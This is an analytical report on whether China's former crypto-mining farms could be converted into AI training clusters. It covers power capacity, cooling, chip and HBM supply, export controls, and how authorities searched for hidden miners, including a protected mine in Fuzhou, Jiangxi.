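On 20 and 21 June 2021, Loto announced that two centres had stopped running because their suppliers were cutting off their power. State Grid's company in Ganzi gave one notice in writing, and a hydropower developer gave the other orally. Loto's third centre had not run that year because it needed modifications. It is unclear whether any of the three was among the 26 named projects.

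A year later, Loto Interactive's *Interim Results for the Six-Month Period Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) set out a plan to demolish the machinery and equipment at all three. The company did not find another use for the sites in the meantime. They had no revenue at all in the first nine months of 2022, according to Crypto Flow Technology's *Major Transaction in Relation to Disposal of Businesses* (2023). (Crypto Flow is the name Loto took after a change of ownership.)

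In January 2023 Loto sold the centres for HK$37 million to a Macau company with "cultural tourism investment" in its name, owned almost entirely by Ke Lizhi. The price implies a value of about HK$12 million (US$1.6 million) for the buildings and equipment, after allowing for the cash held by the subsidiaries sold (HK$34.1 million as of September 2022), their debts and their other financial assets. In early 2021 Loto had paid 88.2 million yuan for 49% of just one of the centres, valuing that centre at 180 million yuan (well over HK$200 million).

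According to the sale documents, an outside valuer searched financial databases, three stock exchanges and Google for a company or sale comparable to Loto's and found none. Crypto Flow Technology said it accepted the price partly because it was difficult to find a buyer for assets that were not operating. Both points suggest that AI companies were not competing for old mining sites in 2022, although a private sale would have been hard for the valuer to find.

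The buyer's plans are unknown, and no record of the three sites after January 2023 has turned up. Ke could have demolished the buildings, left them empty or rented them to someone else. A new owner could have started an AI data centre there since, but nothing in the sale suggests it.

The former owners are easier to follow. Loto bought 1,807 mining machines and leased them to customers in Kazakhstan from October 2021 until unrest and power cuts there left them idle in January 2022. It also opened a small data centre in Hong Kong in November 2021. Its next large site was in Indiana, where it built and opened a centre for crypto miners in less than six months, according to Crypto Flow Technology's *Annual Report 2023*.

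In July 2022, Loto's parent, BIT Mining, agreed to sell its controlling stake in Loto. By the time of its *BTCM 20F 2023FY*, BIT Mining had 82.5 MW running in a venture with Viking Data Centers. It later bought a stake in a mining centre in Ethiopia, and in July 2025 it announced a move into Solana, another cryptocurrency, according to BIT Mining (2025). Neither company used its experience of running power-hungry buildings for AI computing in Sichuan.

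Less is known about the others. An investor in one of the 26 named projects told Feng and Borak about trying to move the farm to Russia. There is no public sign of a new tenant at the huge warehouse in Heishui county, in Aba, where 80,000 machines had run.

### Yunnan, Inner Mongolia and the limits of the search

Mining sites in Yunnan and Inner Mongolia are hard to identify. Forkast reported that Yunnan counted 246 hydropower stations that had supplied miners, but this count does not show how many mining farms there were or what later happened to the buildings.

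Inner Mongolia reported 35 closed companies without giving their names or addresses. Ordos, one of the region's former crypto-mining areas, is roughly 200 kilometres from the big computing cluster at Horinger and 300 from the one at Ulanqab, so its mining farms were not even in the same prefecture as either cluster. Some of the 35 companies may have operated in Ulanqab, but Xinhua describes the city's data centres as rising from grassland, with cranes across the skyline, which suggests new construction rather than converted mining sites.

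The finding that no mine became an AI data centre is based on only four web queries about conversions, one in English and three in Chinese, and the company filings and local news used above. The queries did not cover Yunnan, Ordos, Aba or Ya'an separately, so they could have missed even a prefecture-level match there.

A better search would start by looking up the 26 Sichuan names in China's company register to find owners and addresses. A company that had switched to AI would probably have changed its registered business or leased its building to a firm that had. Satellite images could then show whether the building still stands and whether anyone has added the cooling equipment that AI servers need. Without those checks, the lack of documented cases is fair evidence that reuse was uncommon, but it does not show that reuse never happened.

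### Why Chinese mines were less attractive than American ones

In the United States, conversions are well documented. Bloomberg's *Bitfarms to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining to Focus on AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that the mining company Bitfarms plans to stop mining over two years and convert a site in Washington state to AI or similar computing. The data-centre developer AiOnX took a 77% stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets in a $500 million deal. The main attraction was access to 1.3 GW of power across 15 sites in the United States and Sweden, according to TechRadar's *Cracks in the crypto world*.

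That deal works out at about $385,000 per megawatt. The price of Loto's sites implies only about $4,000 per megawatt, or $13,000 if they could really supply no more than 125 MW. The comparison is rough because Genesis was a working business and its price covered more than land and power lines, but that alone does not explain a gap of thirty to a hundred times. Buyers in America were paying for power connections, which buyers in Sichuan hardly valued.

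Timing explains part of the gap. American miners were still operating when demand for AI computing rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They had staff, power contracts and income from mining while they looked for AI customers. Sichuan's farms had closed 17 months before the release. Loto was already planning to demolish its equipment when ChatGPT appeared, and it agreed to sell the sites only five weeks later.

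Many of the people who might have converted the Chinese sites had also gone abroad. George and colleagues found that exports of mining equipment from China to the United States rose after the ban, and that much of the equipment the United States imported went to states that already had miners, such as Texas and Georgia. Anita Nikolich, a researcher at the blockchain intelligence firm Inca Digital, told Fortune (2024) that Chinese firms owned about a third of American mining infrastructure. Some former operators of Chinese mines may therefore be well placed to convert sites to AI in Texas rather than in China.

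Meanwhile, other customers were buying the electricity that the mining farms had used. The same study estimates that the four main mining provinces increased their power exports to other provinces by 1,679 gigawatt-hours a month after the ban, an average of 2.3 GW. Sichuan and Yunnan accounted for most of the rise. New dams contributed to it, so not all of it was power that miners had given up. Still, a company hoping to restart a closed farm would have had to outbid the buyers in other provinces.

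The law was another obstacle. A data centre could lawfully take over a mining site, but if the site had relied on an illegal private wire, the new owner would have needed a different power supply, which removed much of the reason to buy the site. Inspectors were also looking for miners disguised as data centres, so a company that moved racks of computers into a known mining farm was likely to be inspected.

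Owners had no prospect of a return to mining that might have persuaded them to keep their sites in working order. Crypto Flow Technology expected the ban to last when it agreed to sell, and the ban is still in force. In February 2026, China's central bank and seven other bodies replaced one of the main 2021 notices on virtual currencies. The new rules still require officials to find and close existing mines and strictly prohibit new ones, as 廖 and 夏 (2026) explain in *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*.

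The strongest reason may be that new sites are cheap compared with the chips that go into them. Centrin's first phase in Changji will cost 7.8 billion yuan for 360 MW, or about 22 million yuan per megawatt, which is too little to include AI chips. The Toli project's 2.2 billion yuan for 16,000 petaflops probably does include them. If its chips use about as much power as H100s, the project will need 10 to 21 MW, which works out to 105 to 210 million yuan per megawatt.

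On these figures, the building and power supply make up 10–20% of the total cost. An old mining shed would save only part of that, since it would still need new cooling and probably a new power contract. A delay that left expensive chips idle for a few months could easily cost more than the shed was worth.

Local governments further reduce the cost of a new site. In Yiwu, they offered operators free electricity quotas and subsidies, according to The Decoder, and provided purpose-built premises. An American developer may pay a high price for a mining site because a new grid connection is hard to get, whereas officials in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia are competing to provide one.

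## Judging whether a former mine could run a training cluster

A large former mining farm could supply enough electricity to train a frontier AI model, but almost everything else in the cluster would have to be new. The chips would cost far more than the building and its power connection. China is short of those chips and has plenty of power at better sites, so a former mine makes sense only in unusual cases, such as when a buyer already has chips but has no other site for them.

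### What a mine has and what a cluster needs

Smolaks (2025), in *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*, writes that American miners have two valuable assets, industrial land and plenty of cheap power. Most mines have no batteries, generators or spare cooling equipment, and many don't use ordinary server racks. Some keep their machines outdoors with little more than a shelter from the rain. Miners can accept this because each guess their machines make is independent of the last, so if the power fails for an hour, they lose only an hour's income.

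In a training run, thousands of chips share one calculation and exchange results. If some of them stop, the others have to wait, and the operator loses the work done since the last saved copy of the model. A building without backup power may still be good enough. A cluster that saved its progress every hour and had one two-hour blackout a week would lose up to three of the week's 168 hours, or about 2%. A company that rents out computing could not sell such an unreliable service, but a state body training one model in secret might accept it.

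Sudden changes in load are harder to handle. Chips in a training run tend to start and pause together. ASHRAE's *Retrofit and Modernization Strategies*, a guide from an American engineering society, warns that the chips can briefly draw up to 50% more than their rated power. A large grid can absorb these jumps, but a site fed only by a small dam on a private line would need batteries to smooth the load.

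Mines use fans to blow outside air over the machines. Nvidia's latest systems need liquid cooling because they use 130 kilowatts (kW) or more per rack, which is too much for air. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system is less dense, with 384 chips spread over 16 racks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Figures in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) imply about 1.4 kW per Huawei chip, including its share of the other equipment, or an average of 33 kW per rack. That is below the 50 kW at which ASHRAE advises against relying on air alone. A hall of these chips might therefore manage without liquid cooling, but it would still need much better control of temperature and dust than a mining shed has.

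Rack weight is a problem mainly above the ground floor. A liquid-cooled rack can weigh more than 1,800 kilograms and stand on less than a square metre. A concrete slab on the ground can usually carry that load. The warehouse in Heishui county, however, had mining machines on two floors, and the upper floor would probably need strengthening.

Some mines run on a 10-megabit internet connection, according to ZeusBTC, a vendor of mining equipment. Moving a petabyte of data at that speed would take about 25 years, compared with 22 hours on the dedicated line between Xinjiang and Chongqing. A truck could deliver the data on hard drives instead. The finished model would be easy to take away, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up about 2 terabytes. The fast links between chips come with the AI equipment and don't depend on the site's internet connection. A site without fibre could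 therefore train a model but could not serve many customers with it.

A training cluster needs skilled people on site to repair it and keep it running, which would be harder in a remote valley. If one chip in twenty failed each year, a cluster of 10,000 would lose more than one a day. Huawei's software adds to the work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes frequent crashes and poor documentation, and Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to keep their systems running. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia's. Nvidia would not service smuggled chips.

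### The cost of standing idle

Electricity was a miner's main running cost, so miners could avoid most of their running costs by switching off when power became expensive. AI operators spend most of their money before they switch on. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts (MW) of IT power, or about $38 million per megawatt. Most of that was probably for chips and servers.

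If the Horinger equipment lasts five years, it loses $1.28 billion in value each year, so leaving it idle for a six-month dry season would waste $640 million. Switching it off would save about $46 million in electricity, assuming that cooling and other overheads add 20% to its IT power and that electricity costs 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, as in Hohhot. The loss would be 14 times the saving, or seven times if the equipment lasted ten years.

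Miners trucked their machines to Xinjiang each autumn, but this would be impractical for an AI operator. Epoch AI allows three months to install servers in a finished hall, so a cluster that moved twice a year would spend about half its time being installed.

A better solution is to build a cluster small enough for the dry season. Output from small dams roughly triples in the wet season, so a private dam that could power a 150 MW farm in summer might support only 50 MW all year. The rest of its summer power would remain stranded, which defeats much of the purpose of using the site. A farm with a grid connection can buy power in winter, but at the market price. Inner Mongolia's mines ran mostly on coal power from the grid, so they would not have had this seasonal problem.

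Someone who needed only one training run could use a seasonal site at full power and leave it idle in the dry months. That would be very expensive, but a large enough site could finish the run before the river level dropped.

### How much computing a mine could power

Epoch AI's estimates for two data centres in Inner Mongolia indicate how much computing a megawatt can support. Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 476 per megawatt of IT power. The VNET site in Ulanqab has the equivalent of 123,000 on 221 MW, or 557 per megawatt. Different chips probably explain part of the gap. Epoch AI believes VNET uses Huawei's Ascend 910C, while Horinger also has some of the older, less efficient 910B. The estimates are based on satellite images and other evidence, so the true ratios could differ.

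The power estimates for mines include cooling, so the ratios need to include it too. With overheads of 20%, the official limit at China's hubs, the two sites have about 400 and 460 H100-equivalents per megawatt of total power. An old building with poor cooling would support fewer per megawatt.

The table applies this range to the average mine that Inner Mongolia closed, a large Sichuan farm and the whole pre-ban mining fleet. The 150 MW figure for the Sichuan farm is between the low and high estimates for the Heishui warehouse. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Colossus 2 therefore has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

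The last column shows the time needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 30% of the chips' theoretical speed.

| Site | Total power | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average closed mine, Inner Mongolia | 17 MW | 6,700–7,900 | About 0.6% | 16–19 months |
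| Large farm, Sichuan | 150 MW | 60,000–70,000 | 5–6% | About 2 months |
| All mining before the ban | 6 GW | 2.4–2.8 million | More than twice as large | About 1.5 days, if it could work as one cluster |

The average Inner Mongolian mine is too small to train a competitive frontier model, though it could train a smaller model or fine-tune an existing one. The Sichuan farm could finish the benchmark run within one wet season. If it had only 50 MW all year, the same run would take about six months.

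The figure for the whole fleet is useful only as a total, because the mines were hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart and nobody could have networked them closely enough to train one model together.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, announced a one-trillion-parameter model trained on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If those chips used as much power as the Ascend 910C, the cluster needed about 80 MW, which a few of Sichuan's mining farms could have supplied.

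These comparisons will soon be out of date. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, a farm that could hold 6% as much computing as today's largest site would hold 3% as much as the largest site next summer, unless it received better chips or more power.

### Chips are scarcer than power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation, based on the compute China's models need for training and use, gave nearly the same total, which is encouraging, but the 90% range is still wide, at 1.8 to 4.8 million.

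| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 |

Only the first three groups, about 1.8 million in all, need electricity in China. A reader's comment below the article quotes an official total of 1.59 million petaflops for China's AI computing at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials measured it at 16-bit precision, or half as many if they measured it at 8-bit. The 16-bit figure fits ChinaTalk's estimate well.

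At 400 to 460 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 1.8 million would need 4 to 4.6 gigawatts (GW). The actual figure may be about 1 GW higher because China bought roughly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which each count as only 15% of an H100 but use much more than 15% of an H100's power. China's AI chips together may therefore use about as much electricity as its Bitcoin miners did before the ban.

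China could power far more AI chips than it has. It wastes an average of at least 23 GW of wind and solar power, and its coal plants run at less than half their capacity. More power would add no computing without chips to use it, and another 400,000 H100-equivalents would need only about a gigawatt, less than a thousandth of China's coal capacity. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) similarly judge in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that, in the wider competition, China leads in energy while the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors.

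#### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Together they will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. They would need about 2 GW at the ratios above.

Half of the chips are Ascend 950PRs, which Huawei designed mainly for running trained models. The chips better suited to training come to only about 490,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw a little over 1 GW. If Huawei put all of them into former mines, they would use less than a fifth of the power that miners gave up.

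The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Huawei cannot finish most of its training chips without HBM, however many processors its main chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes. SMIC has capacity to spare. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that a modest expansion of Huawei's production would take at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month, compared with at least 60,000 that SMIC can process on its advanced lines in 2026.

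Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American restrictions took effect, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. It thinks Chinese memory makers can supply enough HBM for only 240,000 Huawei chips this year. Even that may be optimistic, since *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume production by late November. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM.

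The chip shortage could ease by the end of the decade. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, might produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and, in an optimistic scenario, 12–18 million in 2030. At today's efficiency, the chips made in 2030 alone would need 26 to 45 GW, enough to make power a serious constraint. More efficient chips would reduce that figure, but the miners' old 6 GW would cover only a small part of it, and China would have to build much more capacity anyway.

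#### Imports and remote access

Imports could relieve the shortage faster than new factories. In January 2026 the United States began to consider applications to sell Chinese customers Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each approved company could buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

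On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. This estimate is consistent with Washington having approved ten Chinese buyers and several large internet companies having received about 10,000 chips each.

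Another 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow large-scale imports. The quarter's sales are far too small to include them all, so unless the reported number is wrong, Nvidia must have sold most of them in other quarters or not yet recorded the sales. If Beijing let them in, China's domestic stock would grow by about a third, and the added chips would need a little under 1 GW of power, including cooling.

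The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that three million H200 chips would give China more computing than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Even a shipment that large would need less than 5 GW, which is less than mining used, so the Chinese government's willingness to admit them would matter more than the condition of any former mine.

A new American rule also threatens the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also restricts exports to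 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

If the rule worked perfectly, Chinese companies could lose more than a third of the computing in ChinaTalk's estimate. They would then have a stronger reason to train models at home, but the chips in Malaysia would not move to Sichuan. Each chip already in China would become more valuable, so leaving one idle at an unreliable site would cost more.

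### Whether inefficient chips make cheap power more important

Chinese chips use more electricity than the best American ones for the same work, so cheap power ought to matter more in China. Blablová and Rahman's figures show that Huawei's 910C does about half as many calculations per unit of energy as Nvidia's B200. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, which works best where electricity is plentiful.

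Huawei's less efficient chips raise the cost of computing at Horinger, but only slightly. Depreciation over five years comes to about $1.80 per H100-equivalent for each hour of operation, and electricity to about 13 cents. Chips as efficient as the B200 would cut the electricity cost to 6 or 7 cents, so Huawei's inefficiency adds less than 4% to the total.

The discount at a former mine would be even smaller. Before the ban, the grid paid one small Sichuan dam 0.26 yuan per kilowatt-hour. An AI company that got power at that price instead of Hohhot's 0.36 yuan would save less than 4 cents an hour, or about 2% of its total cost. Eight extra days of downtime a year would cancel the saving.

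Cheap power matters much more for old chips. The A100 uses nearly twice as much energy per calculation as the H100. Once a company has written off a chip, it is worth running whenever the work earns more than the electricity costs, as with a miner's old machines. China bought around 320,000 A100 and A800 chips before the export rules tightened. These could run in the wet season and stand idle in winter without much loss, but they would add little to a frontier training run because together they equal only about 100,000 H100s.

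### When an old site would still be worth using

American developers buy mines mainly to avoid waiting years for new substations and transmission lines, as a mining executive explains in an article carried by CARNM, a real-estate association. They do so even though converting a mine can cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

Delays are expensive in China too if a company already has the chips there. At Horinger's costs, leaving enough chips for a 150 MW site in storage would waste roughly $85 million a month. The company could afford to overpay for an old substation and spend heavily on the building if this let it start a few months earlier.

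But new sites in China are quick to build. VNET's first hall in Ulanqab was running by July 2025, about 15 months after the company began clearing land in March 2024. Huawei took 20 months at Horinger. A converted mine would also need time for new cooling, power equipment and servers, so it might save less than a year. It also might not qualify for the subsidies available in official zones.

Companies in a hurry could also use empty racks in existing data centers, which are much closer to ready than a mining shed. Epoch AI cites a reported rack occupancy of about 76% in the Horinger New Area, which leaves nearly a quarter of the racks there empty.

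A sudden release of the H200s in Hong Kong would be the best test of demand for old sites. Companies would need almost 1 GW of space at short notice and might fill the empty racks at these sites before new halls were ready. They would probably want only the larger mines with their own substations, sound ground floors and year-round grid power. Some of the farms in Sichuan's official hydropower zones may have met these conditions. A shed powered by a private line from a small dam would be a poor choice unless the operator also needed secrecy.

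## What the search for hidden miners shows

Secrecy is the best reason to put a training cluster in a former crypto mine. Mines that have operated in China since the 2021 ban offer a test of whether a cluster could stay hidden, because a large mine also needs a great deal of electricity. Chinese authorities have spent five years looking for mines, yet in mid-2026 miners in the country were probably still using 2 to 3 gigawatts (GW), perhaps half as much as all of China's AI chips. The test is imperfect because a surviving mine may have escaped notice or may be protected by local officials, and published evidence seldom shows which.

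### The false zero of 2021

The Cambridge map showed no mining in China in July and August 2021. That October, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) said the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining there. Seven months later, the Cambridge centre published its next figures, which gave China 22.3% of the world's hash rate in September 2021 and 21.1% in January 2022, second only to the United States.

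The researchers concluded that the zero reading for China had probably been wrong. Cambridge Judge Business School explains that miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites for 30 exahashes per second (EH/s) within a month. More likely, many had kept mining and connected to their pools through foreign proxy servers. As they grew more confident, they switched to Chinese proxies, which reduced their income less.

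The centre's figures support this explanation. They imply a world total of about 121 EH/s in August and 137 in September, a rise of 16 EH/s. China's recorded hash rate rose by 30 EH/s over the same period, so about 14 EH/s on the map must have shifted to China from other countries. The American share was 27.7% in September, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (2022). That is about 38 EH/s, down from 43 in August, although American miners were expanding. Unless the pools' sample had changed, some of the machines recorded as American had probably been in China all along.

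Even so, many mines did close. China had about 83 EH/s before the ban (46% of the 180 EH/s that the network reached in mid-May), so September's figure was a little over a third of that.

### How much power the hidden miners use

For recent years, the best estimates come from Luxor, a mining-services company that publishes the Hashrate Index. Luxor combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and the use of control software like its own, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Its estimates therefore depend less on internet addresses than the Cambridge map did. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 14.1% of world mining, or about 145 EH/s, in October 2025.

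Converting these figures to gigawatts takes two different rates, because mining machines have become much more efficient. In 2021, one EH/s needed 70 to 82 megawatts (MW), including overheads. By 2026, modern machines used 14 to 17 joules per trillion guesses, and those that used more than 25 were losing money, according to Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*. One joule per trillion guesses equals one megawatt per EH/s. If the average Chinese machine uses between 17 and 25 joules, and overheads add 10%, one EH/s needs about 19 to 28 MW. For October 2025, the calculation is:

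- low estimate: 145 EH/s × 17 MW × 1.1 = 2.7 GW
- high estimate: 145 EH/s × 25 MW × 1.1 = 4.0 GW

The table uses the same method for the other dates. The figures up to January 2022 come from Cambridge and the later ones from Luxor, so small differences between the two series mean little.

| Date | China's share of world mining | Hash rate (EH/s) | Estimated power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2021 | 0% recorded | 0 recorded | Unknown |
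| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | 2.1–2.5 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | 2.8–3.2 |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | 2.7–4.0 |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | 2.3–3.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 12.0% | 120 | 2.2–3.3 |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | 2.2–3.2 |

China's share of world mining fell by almost half between 2022 and 2026, but its miners' power use changed much less because the global network had grown. Global hashrate was back near 1,100 EH/s in late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second*. If China had kept its June share, its miners were using 2.5 to 3.7 GW then.

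Other analysts think the share is higher. CryptoQuant, a data firm, estimated 15–20% in November 2025, which would be 2.9 to 5.7 GW. The top of that range is close to the 6.4 GW estimated for April 2021, before the ban.

### The return to Xinjiang and the shutdown of December 2025

Sales of mining machines also point to a revival. Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025). An unnamed source said the share was above 50% in the second quarter of 2025. Making and selling the machines is legal in China. Uncertainty over American tariffs hurt Canaan's sales in the United States, which explains part of the rise in China's share, so the percentages overstate the growth in Chinese mining.

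A miner in Xinjiang named Wang told Reuters that the region had a lot of energy it could not send elsewhere and that new mines were under construction. A source at a machine maker said another reason was that indebted local governments had built too many data centres, creating a glut of power and computing capacity. That would make idle data centres a natural place to hide miners, though Reuters did not identify any that rented space to miners.

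Luxor publishes no breakdown by province. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) relies on people in the supply chain, who reported large deliveries of machines to Xinjiang throughout 2025, and on anonymous rumours of police raids.

In mid-December 2025, miners in Xinjiang switched off up to 100 EH/s of mining capacity, according to industry sources quoted in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025). Harper estimated the lost load at 1.3 to 1.63 GW, which matches 400,000 to 500,000 machines at 3.25 kilowatts each. Kevin Zhang of Nakamoto Holdings, a Bitcoin company, estimated up to 2 GW including supporting equipment.

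Harper used the Antminer S19 as the typical machine, but 400,000 units of even the faster Pro version would produce only 44 EH/s. If the loss was 100 EH/s, most of the machines must have been newer. At 14 to 17 joules per trillion guesses, they would have drawn 1.4 to 1.7 GW, so the power estimate is plausible even if the S19 was not the typical machine.

The effect seems to have been smaller or shorter than the first reports suggested. Luxor's estimate for China fell by only 20 EH/s between October and January. Philpot's first-quarter update estimated that about 400,000 machines had been shut down, but the next update suggested that operators had moved rather than left the business.

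In the third-quarter update, Philpot attributes a further decline in China's hash rate to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. However, China's hash rate fell by 8% between the January and June estimates, while the world total fell by 12%, so low bitcoin prices could explain the whole decline.

One of Harper's sources said the trouble began when the authorities investigated operators who had advertised their mines on TikTok and Rednote, a Chinese social network. This account comes from a single anonymous source, but it is consistent with how much electricity the miners used. They were buying more than a gigawatt, so at least some power companies must have known about large users long before the inspectors arrived. Harper also reports that miners close to the Communist Party received favourable treatment.

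### How the authorities searched

To find hidden miners under the national notice of September 2021, market regulators were to check company registrations while power companies looked for abnormal consumption, telecom companies examined internet traffic and banks watched for unusual payments, according to Science and Technology Daily's *密织防范网络，淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”* (2022). Xinhua reported that preventing new mines counted in the assessment of local governments' energy-saving work, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

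Internet traffic exposes even very small mines. Miners have to stay in contact with their pools, and investigators know the addresses of the large pools, so state-owned telecom companies can list the customers who connect to them, phone those customers and send inspectors. The Block's *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown* (2021) describes a document, apparently from an investigation in Shanghai, that matched miners' addresses with their pools and the currencies they mined.

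The east-coast province of Jiangsu used this method in October 2021 and found 4,502 addresses. They sent about 137 megabits a second to mining pools and used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Forkast's *China’s Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining*. That is an average load of 11 megawatts, or 2.4 kilowatts per address, which is less than one modern mining machine uses. The total was 0.01% of Jiangsu's electricity demand, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). A power company would have struggled to find most of these users from their bills.

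A computer's connection to a mining pool does not prove that its owner is mining. Investigators in neighbouring Zhejiang found 4,699 addresses and traced 183 of them to 78 state-owned bodies. They concluded that 34 of these bodies were mining deliberately, while 32 had computers infected with mining software, according to Forkast. They seized 68 machines and punished 48 people.

Miners soon adapted. Many used virtual private networks, especially after F2Pool, a large mining pool, stopped accepting customers who connected from inside China. To avoid unusual electricity bills, some ran their machines for only part of the week or put them in factories that already used a lot of power. Others spread their machines over several locations or used off-grid power.

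Data centres needed separate rules because miners were posing as data-research and storage companies (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). In 2022, Gansu told companies setting up data centres to monitor their power and water consumption and how much of their capacity was in use, according to CoinGeek. CoinGeek also mentions hotlines elsewhere in China for reporting miners. Forkast's *Gansu Province warns no crypto mining within national data centers* explains that the mining ban covered server rooms in the East Data West Computing programme.

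Shanghai gave its data-centre operators until 25 June 2022 to sign a pledge that they would not mine. In the notice, the city's economic and development commissions (2022) also told operators to check their own customers, and threatened higher electricity prices and damage to their credit records if they broke the pledge. New rules at Harbin Engineering University (2022) assigned named staff to look for mining in the data centre's traffic logs and block it.

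### What the searches found

The large published results of the search came early. Inner Mongolia closed 45 mining projects in the first nine months of 2021, which officials expected to save 6.58 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, an average load of 750 MW. Yunnan cut off illegal supply from small hydropower stations, which came to another 2 TWh a year. That is 230 MW if the miners ran all year, or about 460 MW if they ran only in the wet half. Many of these mines had operated fairly openly before the ban, so finding them was a weak test of the search methods.

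Later seizures were far smaller. Forkast reports seizures of 2,957 machines in the city of Dongguan between October 2021 and March 2022, 554 in Yunfu and just over 60 in Mudanjiang. At 3.25 kW each, together they would have used less than 12 MW, under 1% of the load that the Cambridge data imply for January 2022.

The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021. If each used as much power as the average address in Jiangsu, the total was about 260 MW, roughly a tenth of the power used by Chinese mining at the time. The true load was probably higher because a large farm can connect thousands of machines through one address. For the same reason, counting addresses is a poor way to measure large sites.

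Science and Technology Daily reported that China had basically eliminated large mines by the end of 2021. That would fit the Cambridge figures only if the remaining miners were very scattered. Even at 1 MW per site, they would have needed about 3,000 sites. Some large mines probably survived, particularly where local officials or power companies protected them.

### A hidden mine with official protection

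The closest precedent for a state-backed cluster is a mine in Fuzhou, Jiangxi province (not the larger coastal city with the same English name). From 2017 to 2020, a company there ran 160,000 mining machines and used a tenth of the city's electricity. It posed as a big-data and cloud-computing business with the help of Xiao Yi, the city's Communist Party chief, according to *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession* (Shen, 2023). Xiao told the company to "put up a performance" when other officials inspected it. He also had government departments hide its power use by inventing statistics and recording the electricity under different categories.

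A lawsuit gives a better idea of the site's size. Genesis Mining, a foreign partner that supplied the equipment, demanded the return of 60,580 Antminer S9s and 560,000 graphics cards, according to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021). The S9s would have drawn about 73 MW. The graphics cards would have added 84 MW, assuming 150 watts each. If everything ran at once, the mine used close to 160 MW, enough to train a large AI model in about two months.

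The company stopped passing on Genesis's earnings in September 2018, and Genesis sued the following year. When the case met local resistance, Genesis raised it through the German embassy, and it eventually reached China's Supreme Court. The Block credits the attention from senior officials with exposing the real business, which electricity data had not revealed. In August 2023, a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for taking bribes and abusing power, Shen reported.

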